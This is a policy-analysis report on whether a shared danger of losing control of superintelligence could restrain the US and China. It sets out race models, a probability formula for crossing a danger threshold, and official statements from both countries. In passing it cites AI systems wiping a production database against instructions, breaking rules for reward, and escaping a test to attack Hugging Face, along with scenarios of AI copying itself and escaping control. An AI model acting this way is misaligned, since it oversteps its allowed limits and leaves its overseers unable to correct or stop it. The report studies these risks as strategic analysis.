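# How rival states can disagree about AI danger: the threshold, the rival's position, and confidence

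## Why a shared danger might restrain rivals, and the three estimates this depends on

Shared-fate restraint is a state's decision to hold back from building a dangerous AI system because a loss of control anywhere would harm both it and its rival. The idea comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far outdo them. Some analysts expect the first state that reaches superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, and that expectation gives the United States and China a motive to race. But these systems might escape their makers' control, and the damage could spread beyond the country that built them.

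No state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They cite the Cold War precedent of the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A Soviet warhead fired without Moscow's orders would have endangered the United States too. Each AI power likewise has a reason to stop short of the danger, to want its rival to do the same, and even to give its rival safety research.

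The argument requires only that each state act in its own interest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with the assumptions of people who favour a race, above all that superintelligence would overpower a great power's armed forces. They reply that a superintelligence this powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They take no position on how likely this is. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

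In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each decide to race or to pause. Racing brings speed, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They call the catastrophe a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and technological uncertainty is set low (0.1), their formulas imply that a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if it rates the catastrophe at more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the rival races, pausing is better only above about 8.9 times that value. Between those two figures, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

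Both states in this model use the same 15 percent figure, but real governments have no agreed figure. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on their perception of the danger, and they leave the case of rivals with differing beliefs to future work.

### Restraint without a threat

Shared-fate restraint is easy to mistake for deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state seeks a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals will act to disable the project, and that fear of this sabotage should discourage the attempt.

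The shared-danger argument is half of their case. They write, "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened", and add that survival is also at stake if the rival keeps control of a powerful AI. An AI that escapes control endangers its builder as much as everyone else, so the builder has its own reason to stop. If the builder keeps control, only the other state is in danger, and it must give the builder a comparable reason to stop by threatening the project.

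Sabotage therefore requires much more of a government than shared-fate restraint does. The government must be able to see the rival's project and reach it, and it must accept the risk that an attack would start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity, though they allow that clear signs of a runaway advance might change this. Shared-fate restraint does not depend on any capacity to attack. A state whose data centres nobody could attack would still have reason to stop if it believed that its next system might escape. But the shared danger gives a state no reason to stop if it believes that it can keep control, and then only the threat of sabotage remains.

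History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* compares nuclear rivals to two quarrelling climbers on one rope. Either can threaten to jump, but the threat is hard to believe because the jump would kill both. Shared-fate restraint avoids this problem because one climber could cause the fall without choosing to, by misjudging the ground.

### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that a state or developer can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is doing serious harm. Official definitions differ. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two of the most prominent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers even an AI agent that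 buys something when its user only asked it to find the cheapest option. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

To find out what researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues read 130 works and picked out 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used that damage as a stand-in both for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they derive three degrees:

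- **Deviation** is minor harm that people can easily stop. In one real case a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until engineers pull the machines offline.
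- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. Extinction is the main example.

They do not count Deviation as loss of control proper. They set the lower limit of the bounded degree at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure adapted from a US assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded degree and four in the strict one. The measure is crude because it uses the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief.

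The degree of a loss of control determines how much of the danger rivals share. A strict loss of control can begin in one country and reach every other, and Stix and colleagues infer that every nation has a self-interest in others avoiding it. A bounded one may stay within a region, and a government might see a rival's crippled power grid as the rival's problem, or even as an opportunity. The claim that nobody gains from a rival's failure is therefore strongest for superintelligence and weaker for lesser accidents, so restraint based on shared danger relies on a kind of event that nobody has experienced directly.

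Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can pinpoint when control was lost, especially beforehand. Some small deviations may be early warnings. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. One government could read such an incident as a sign that the danger is near, and another as an ordinary security failure.

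### Two climbers in fog

Suppose the two climbers are crossing a plateau in thick fog, with a cliff somewhere ahead. Each gains by being in front, but they are roped together, so if one goes over the edge, both do. They have to estimate three things.

One of the three estimates is where the danger threshold lies, meaning the level of AI capability at which loss of control becomes likely. Stix and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become critical. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared trusting that the danger will never arrive to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of fuel first. Unlike a fall from a cliff, though, loss of control may happen gradually over a range of capability levels.

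Each state must also estimate its rival's position. A state's position is the capability level that its AI systems have reached. Each state knows its own position fairly well but must infer its rival's from indirect evidence. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state is therefore somewhat uncertain even about its own position.

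Climbers also differ in how sure they are of these guesses. A state's spread is the width of the range in which it believes the true value lies, and the narrower that range, the more confident the state is. A climber who puts the edge between 40 and 60 metres ahead has a spread of 20 metres, while one who puts it between 10 and 200 metres ahead has a spread of 190 metres. The first climber is more confident, whether or not the edge is within that climber's range.

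A change in one estimate can reverse a government's choice even when the facts stay the same. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States on the brink of superintelligence that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and it considers that outcome equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it had put the Chinese chance at 5 percent, it would have stopped. Caution on one side is not enough either, since the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone, as Rendall and colleagues note. Each state's three estimates combine into the chance it sees of a system crossing the threshold, and restraint requires both states to judge that chance high enough.

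### Margin and lead

On the plateau, the margin is the distance between a system's position and the danger threshold. It is easy to confuse with the lead, which is the distance between the two rivals' positions and does not depend on where the threshold is.

If the cliff is at 100 metres and the climbers are at 70 and 60, the lead is 10 metres and the margins are 30 and 40. After both walk another 25 metres, the margins have shrunk to 5 and 15 but the lead is still 10, so someone watching only the lead would see no change.

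Public debate is mostly about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who insisted in September 2026 that "We are leading China, and all others". Even if he is right, we can't infer from his statement how close either country is to losing control.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it on safety work at the critical moment. A state that is far enough ahead can pause without being overtaken, but it has to recognise the moment, which takes a reasonably accurate estimate of the threshold, and then it has to stop. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival that expects to lose the race may attack, so the leader is safe from attack only if the rival still thinks it can win. That means a close race, in which the leader has no time to pause for safety work.

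The lead still matters to restraint because it affects how tempting it is to race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the capability gap affects who is likely to win, and under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard gambles on catching up. The model doesn't include a margin, meaning the distance between current systems and the danger threshold. A winner that raced faces the same 15 percent chance of catastrophe however capable its system is, whereas a real government must judge whether the next system will cross the threshold.

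### What a confident government is confident about

People who call a government confident about AI may mean that it holds a narrow range of estimates, the sense defined above. A very narrow range is hard to justify for the threshold. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found little reason to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

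They may mean instead that new evidence does not move it. This resistance is separate from the width of the range. Suppose a climber places the edge 50 metres away, give or take 5, and a sounding device reads 20 metres. If she trusts the device to within 5 metres, the standard calculation, which weights each estimate by its precision, gives 35 metres. If she trusts it only to within 50 metres, she moves her estimate by about 30 centimetres. Her companion is far less sure of the edge, give or take 50 metres, but he trusts the device only to within 500, so he also moves his estimate by about 30 centimetres. A government that admits its ignorance can therefore be as hard to persuade as one that claims to know, if it distrusts the other side's evidence.

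Or they may mean that the government is certain about what its rival believes. A climber may have no idea where the edge is and still feel sure that her companion thinks it is far away. She will then expect him to keep walking, which in a trust dilemma gives her a reason to keep walking too. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that access to information about the other side's beliefs would affect whether a pause is rational, but their model does not include such access.

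Two rivals who share a danger may fail to restrain each other because they disagree about the threshold where it begins, because one misjudges the other's position, or because each is too sure of its own estimates to take the other's seriously. Which of these disagreements weakens restraint most? If both states admit they do not know where the threshold is, and each knows the other admits it, can that shared uncertainty restrain them?

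## How the three estimates combine in one calculation

A formula can combine the three estimates into the chance that a system will cross the danger threshold. The formula is this report's own illustration and is as simple as possible, but its parts are ordinary. Engineers use the same calculation to find the chance that a load exceeds a beam's strength when they know neither exactly. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes a growing literature on ecosystems that also treats a tipping point as a level the decision-maker doesn't know but can assign probabilities to.

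### The chance of crossing

Put capability on a scale of points, like metres across the climbers' plateau. The points are arbitrary and only the distances between them matter. "Position" here means the level that a state's next system would reach if the state went ahead. The probability that a state sees of that system crossing the danger threshold is then

Φ((position − threshold) / spread)

The part in brackets is minus the margin, counted in spreads. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. If a state expects its system to land exactly on the threshold, half of the curve lies to the left and the chance of crossing is 50 percent. If it expects the system to fall one spread short, the chance is 16 percent, and at two spreads short it is 2.3 percent. A reader can check these figures with NIST's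 *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards agency that lists the area between the middle of the curve and a given point. For one spread the area is 0.3413, and subtracting that from the 0.5 in each half of the curve leaves about 0.16.

The width of a range depends on how sure a state wants to be that the true value is inside it, so the formula needs a fixed measure of width. The spread here is one standard deviation, so the state thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within one spread of its best estimate.

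The combined spread includes doubt about both the threshold and the position. If the two doubts are independent, their squares add. A state whose threshold estimate has a spread of 16 and whose position estimate has a spread of 12 has a combined spread of 20, because 16² + 12² = 20². If instead the same faulty tests push both estimates in the same direction, the errors partly cancel and the combined spread is smaller.

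Even if the real threshold is sharp, a state that doesn't know where it is faces a risk that rises gradually. With an estimated threshold of 100 and a spread of 20, the chance of crossing is 2.3 percent for a system at 60, 16 percent at 80 and 50 percent at 100. The blog post *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) concludes that ecosystem managers should not treat an unknown threshold as a cliff edge.

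### The cut-off

How high must the chance be before a state prefers to stop? Suppose that going ahead gains G if the system stays below the threshold and costs L if it crosses, and count holding back as zero. If p is the chance of crossing, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, so that the state does better to hold back, whenever p is greater than

G / (G + L)

Researchers who study medical decisions use the same reasoning to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version before amending it. In that version, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here the treatment is restraint. Its benefit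 is the loss the state avoids if the danger is real (L), and its harm is the gain the state gives up if the danger is not real (G), so the threshold becomes G/(G + L). Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that doctors often act on thresholds that differ from the calculated ones, partly because people do not weigh outcomes by their average value. Governments may also depart from the calculated threshold.

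If the loss is ten times the gain, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. It is 50 percent if the loss equals the gain, and about 1 percent if the loss is a hundred times the gain. Nobody knows the true ratio, and ten is just a convenient figure, but there is some reason to put L well above G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a race model that counts conquest by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since a state would rather lose to other people than to a misaligned AI. It also defends using just two outcomes, on the grounds that a more detailed list of good and bad results would lead to the same conclusions as some single probability of a very bad one.

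G must be the extra gain from going ahead, which may be much less than the whole prize. By the formula above, the 15 percent risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues justifies restraint only if the loss is more than 5.7 times the gain. Yet evenly matched rivals in their model can both prefer to pause when the loss is only about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If both states pause, each still wins half the time. Racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning only to about 82 percent, so it would risk catastrophe for a fraction of the prize.

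Assigning a value of zero to holding back also assumes that the rival holds back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that if the rival goes ahead anyway, the size of the shared loss may cancel out of the comparison.

### A reference case and three changes to it

Suppose a state puts the threshold at 100 and the next system at 80, with a spread of 20. It then estimates a 16 percent chance of crossing. If the loss is ten times the gain, the cut-off is 9.1 percent, so the state holds back. Each of the other rows in the table changes only one estimate. The last column shows the smallest ratio of loss to gain at which the state would hold back, given the chance of crossing in that row.

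| Case | Threshold | Position | Spread | Chance of crossing | Loss needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16% | 5.3 times the gain |
| More distant threshold | 120 | 80 | 20 | 2.3% | 43 times |
| Less capable system | 100 | 60 | 20 | 2.3% | 43 times |
| Narrower spread | 100 | 80 | 5 | 0.003% | about 32,000 times |

Any one of the three changes takes the chance below the cut-off, so the state goes ahead. Any one of these much smaller changes would also be enough: raising the threshold by 7 points, lowering the system's position by 7 points, or narrowing the spread from 20 to just under 15.

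The table does not show which of the three estimates matters most, because dividing a spread by four and moving an estimate by 20 points are not equal amounts of disagreement. The figure for confidence, 0.003 percent, is also sensitive to small doubts, because it comes from the far end of a bell curve and assumes the state's confidence is fully justified. If the state allows one chance in twenty that its narrow estimate rests on a mistake and that the spread of 20 is right, the chance of crossing rises to 0.8 percent, about 250 times higher. The decision changes less easily than the figure, because the state would hold back only if it put the chance of such a mistake above 57 percent.

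Scientists on the Manhattan Project tried to narrow this kind of doubt. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), he privately urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that the disaster was improbable, and the project went on, although Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test explosion. Their best guess had probably always been that the atmosphere would not burn, but the calculations could make the remaining chance small enough to accept.

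The decision also depends on which doubt the state removes. A combined spread of 20 can come from 16 points of doubt about the threshold and 12 about the position. If the state learned from perfect intelligence that the system was at 80, the spread would fall to 16 and the chance of crossing to 10.6 percent, still above the cut-off. If it learned from perfect science that the threshold was at 100, the spread would fall to 12 and the chance to 4.8 percent, and the state would go ahead. With these numbers, even perfect intelligence about a rival's data centres would not change the decision, because most of the doubt is about the threshold.

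### Why the two equal figures mislead

The table shows 2.3 percent for both a more distant threshold and a less capable system. The two changes are interchangeable for a single system because the formula uses only the margin, but they are not interchangeable for two rivals.

Suppose both states expect their next systems to stand at 80, the same threshold applies to both, and the only uncertainty is where that threshold lies. If a state raises its estimate of the threshold from 100 to 120, its estimate of the chance that its own system will cross falls from 16 to 2.3 percent, and its estimate for the rival's system falls by the same amount. If it instead keeps its estimate of the threshold at 100 and lowers its estimate of the rival's system from 80 to 60, only the rival's chance of crossing falls. The state still sees a 16 percent chance that its own system will cross, so that risk gives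 it as much reason to hold back as before.

The gap is wider for the chance that anyone loses control, which is what shared-fate restraint is about. Because both systems have the same threshold, the less capable one can't cross it unless the more capable one would too, so the chance that at least one crosses is the chance that the more capable one does. That chance starts at 16 percent. Moving the threshold to 120 cuts it to 2.3 percent, while moving the rival's system down to 60 leaves it at 16 percent.

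An estimate of the rival's position changes this total if it puts the rival in front. A state that believes its rival's next system will reach 100 sees a 50 percent chance of disaster, whatever it does about its own system at 80. The estimate may also lead the state to race harder or wait longer, which the crossing formula alone can't capture. But a mistake about the threshold has a wider effect than one about the rival's position, because it distorts a state's view of every system in the world rather than one country's.

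### More doubt cannot end restraint in a single decision

A wider spread pushed the reference state towards restraint, and this was not just a result of the particular numbers used. A state that has decided to hold back will continue to do so as it becomes less sure of its estimates, if its best guesses stay the same and it meets two conditions. First, its range must be symmetric, meaning it thinks it is as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other, and must widen evenly around the same centre. Second, its cut-off must be below one half, meaning it minds the loss more than it wants the gain.

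If the state's best guess puts the system short of the threshold, the chance of crossing is below 50 percent. As the spread grows, the margin between the best guess and the threshold amounts to fewer spreads, so the chance rises towards 50 percent. A chance that was already above the cut-off therefore stays above it.

If the best guess puts the system at or past the threshold, the chance of crossing is at least 50 percent, however wide the spread. More doubt can lower that chance from, say, 84 percent towards 50, but no further. If the state's cut-off is below 50 percent, the chance stays above it, so more doubt does not switch the state from restraint to racing.

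The opposite switch is possible. The state in the last row of the table goes ahead at a spread of 5, but if it gradually lost confidence, the chance it saw would reach 9.1 percent at a spread of about 15, and from there on it would hold back.

If either condition fails, greater doubt can lead a state to go ahead. Suppose a state wants the gain twice as much as it minds the loss, so its cut-off is 67 percent, and its best guess puts the system 20 points past the threshold. With a spread of 20, it sees an 84 percent chance of crossing and holds back. With a spread of 60, it sees a 63 percent chance and gambles. Lopsided doubt can have the same effect even when a state fears the loss far more than it wants the gain and has a cut-off of 9.1 percent. Suppose this state thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 130. A system at 80 then has a one in six chance of crossing,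 so the state holds back. If the state then hears that the threshold could be as high as 230, but no lower than 70, the chance drops to one in sixteen and it goes ahead. A government can therefore decide to go ahead because it has heard only about uncertainty that makes the system seem safer.

Roussel and colleagues find that technological uncertainty, which in their model determines how far luck decides the race, also favours a pause. It is separate from uncertainty about where danger begins. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage. If technological uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival once the catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 1.6. Against a rival that races, the figure falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

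The proof applies to the choice between going ahead and stopping, but not to how much precaution to take. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found that as uncertainty grows, the best amount of precaution can first rise and then fall.

The crossing formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a state has a margin of 20 and can make a concession by making its system one point less capable. At a spread of 5, the concession lowers the chance of crossing by about 0.002 percentage points, because the state already feels safe. At a spread of 20, it lowers the chance by 1.2 percentage points. At a spread of 200, it lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, because the threshold could be almost anywhere and one point makes little difference. A state that is deeply unsure may therefore see good reason to stop altogether but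 little reason to slow down slightly. This matters for diplomacy because a slight slowdown is usually easier to agree on than a halt.

### What the formula leaves out

Governments decide again with each new system, and what happened last time is evidence. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies users of a shared resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if the level falls too low. Each time they draw more water than before and nothing happens, they learn that the new level is safe, but not how much closer they have come to the level that would ruin the reservoir. In the terms used here, a state that has reached 80 without harm can rule out every threshold below 80, and what remains of its range is lopsided. The proof above then no longer applies to that state, and each step in a series of small ones could look safe enough to take.

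In Diekert's model, users find out at once if they have crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, drop that assumption. Their example is a skater on thinning ice. The first crack means that he has passed the threshold, but the ice may hold for a while longer. In their model, a decision-maker sees only the final collapse, not the crack, so they must always allow for some probability that an earlier step has already triggered a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié call this probability the legacy of the past. It shrinks as time passes without a collapse or any further advance, and it is larger after a fast recent advance than after a slow one to the same level.

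AI could easily have this structure, because people may not be able to tell when they lost control. If nobody notices a crossing, a state could count a dangerous system as safe. Liski and Salanié find that a larger legacy calls for pulling back if caution now would reduce the eventual harm. If it would not, the best policy in their model is a kind of fatalism, in which the planner pushes on and enjoys the gains while they last. The crossing formula can't represent either response, because it assumes the state already knows whether it has crossed the threshold.

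It also makes danger depend on capability alone. The older models of AI races make it depend mainly on how much safety the developers choose. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, and the winner causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its level, so a winner that chose 0.9 runs a 10 percent risk however powerful its AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues build on the same assumption. These models have no danger threshold for the rivals to disagree about, but they capture the temptation to skimp on safety to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect the risk to grow when developers move quickly and with less care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can learn to make a technology less risky before they deploy it, which is itself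 a reason to wait.

A simple way to include safety work in the formula is to let it move the threshold. If better methods of control raise a state's threshold from 100 to 120, the chance that its system at 80 crosses falls from 16 to 2.3 percent. If haste lowers the threshold to 90, the chance rises to 31 percent. Each rival then has its own threshold, which depends on how careful it is, so a system that is safe in one country might not be safe in the other. A state that has raised its threshold to 120 through safety work arrives at the same 2.3 percent as a state that has done no safety work and merely believes that the danger is far away. Both go ahead, and a rival that sees only the decision can't tell which kind of state it is dealing with.

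## The case that disagreement over where danger begins does most harm

A state that puts the danger threshold far away sees little risk in any system, its own or its rival's, so it doesn't share a cautious rival's fear. Suppose two rivals both expect their next systems to stand at 80 on the scale used above, with a spread of 20 and a cut-off of 9.1 percent. The cautious one puts the threshold at 100, sees a 16 percent chance of crossing it and wants to hold back. The unworried one puts it at 160, sees a chance of about 0.003 percent and goes ahead. The cautious state must then decide whether to stop alone. In a trust dilemma, one state's distant estimate of the threshold can be enough to make both race.

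The reason for ranking this disagreement above the others is that very little can correct it.

### Why a distant estimate is hard to correct

Inspecting a rival's system can show how capable it is, but not where the danger threshold lies. If inspectors tell the unworried state that its rival's system stands at 100, not 80 as it had thought, its estimate of the chance that the system will cross the threshold rises from 0.003 percent to 0.13 percent, still far below its cut-off. With the same spread, the estimate would not reach the cut-off until a system stood at about 133. If the cautious state is right about the threshold, somebody will have lost control long before that.

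Experience doesn't help much either. Each advance that ends without disaster rules out some low thresholds, but a state that puts the threshold at 160 never believed it was that low. Only crossing the threshold would prove the state wrong, and people may not notice when they cross it, as Liski and Salanié show with their example of a skater.

A leader who is afraid of losing control will call for a slowdown, and so may a leader who only wants to keep others from catching up. Suppose frightened leaders make such a call nine times in ten, and leaders who only want to hold others back make it three times in ten. The unworried state thinks the danger is remote and assumes that well-informed people elsewhere agree, so it starts by giving a 10 percent chance that the rival's fear is real. After hearing the call, it should raise that to 25 percent by Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability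 on new evidence. A state that started at 60 percent should go to 82 percent. These numbers are only meant to illustrate how the same call can convince a state that is already worried and leave another thinking it is probably a trick.

### How China's state media answered the American warnings

Something close to this happened in September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for companies to slow the advance of their most capable systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in China's state media, the Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before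 the guest list is announced".

These were newspaper editorials. The government replied through a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interests. That weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime.

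The replies fit the prediction that an unworried state will read caution as a manoeuvre, but they don't prove it. In the passages CNA quotes, neither paper denied that AI could escape control. The Global Times even used the danger as an argument, warning that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily objected to who had written the rules. A government that took the danger seriously might also object to a pause designed by its rival's companies, particularly if it was behind and expected the pause to keep it there.

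### What Chinese institutions have written about losing control

According to CNA, Chinese policymakers usually see AI as a powerful but governable technology, and think standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue systems. Both are outside interpretations, and the Chinese government has also published a good deal on the subject itself.

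In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw an AI safety framework that already included loss of control. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The regulator's expanded version a year later added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and two ministries named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misbehaviour. President Xi Jinping said in July that China must ensure AI "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

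The most striking statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and might even threaten human survival. It adds that such risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone, which is nearly the premise of shared-fate restraint.

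Readers disagree about how much weight the passage carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The passage is one item in a long list that includes deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown. The remedies set out in an extract in the Qiushi website's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026) include safety red lines that nobody may cross, but cooperation is to start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings,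 public health and disaster relief. Two weeks later, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked the American "AI freak-out" and described Chinese debate as more clear-eyed.

We can't infer from China's refusal to slow down where its government puts the threshold. A government that sees real danger may still go ahead if it values the gain enough or trusts regulation to make its systems safer.

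Chinese officials might also think the danger is close, but only for Americans. After OpenAI's systems broke out of a test in July and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) concluded in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, that loss of control was a real risk. Zhong blamed the risk largely on the United States, saying it lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong's answer is to speed up governance while continuing to develop AI.

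To put the same reasoning into the crossing formula, suppose a state considers itself careful and its rival careless, and puts its own threshold at 140 and the rival's at 100, with both systems at 80. It sees a 16 percent chance that the rival will lose control and a 0.13 percent chance that it will do so itself. It fears a loss of control and would like the rival to stop, but that fear gives it almost no reason to stop its own work. Washington could reason this way about Beijing. Two states that both reasoned this way would agree that the world was in danger, and both would continue their work.

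### Chinese advisers, scholars and laboratories

Chinese experts close to the government disagree with each other. Gao Wen sits on the country's national advisory committee for AI strategy and runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that worries alone don't justify limits on it, according to Sia.ru's *Chinese Experts See No Need to Slow AI Development*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the bounds of their design or change their own goals. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, published in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes AI as a tool with no mind of its own and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

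Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences takes nearly the opposite view. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, he said it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He added that a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but could not make it safe for everyone without global cooperation. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own.

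jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If that is right, it would explain much of their calm. But somebody who expects progress to level off near human ability doesn't necessarily place the danger threshold far away. They may agree that superintelligence would be uncontrollable but doubt that anyone will build it. New systems can disprove that belief about future positions by exceeding human ability, but there is no such early test for the belief that superintelligence would be controllable.

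The evidence for the claim is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that the head of Alibaba, Wu Yongming, has called artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal", and jacquesthibs notes that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* makes a narrower version of the claim that may be more accurate. It says that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a route to AGI, but they don't picture a rapid explosion in which software builds better software. Even so, the state press has reported rapid progress. Wei Liang (2026) wrote in the People's Daily article *Contributing a Chinese Plan to a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* that models are already "superhuman" in some fields and that the length of certain software tasks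 the best agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

### What Washington has said

President Trump heard the same warnings from American developers and also looked for a motive behind them. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that on 13 September he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for exaggerating the risks and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology. Two weeks later he compared the fears to "hoaxes" such as global warming. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

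China Daily suspected the American developers of protecting America's lead, while Trump suspected those who wanted brakes of giving that lead away. These explanations contradict each other, but both account for the warnings without appealing to the danger, as one would expect from people who don't think the danger is near. Trump's reason for going ahead was also about the lead, not the margin.

He later softened, saying on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "It may be too super." In neither remark did he specify the level of capability at which danger begins.

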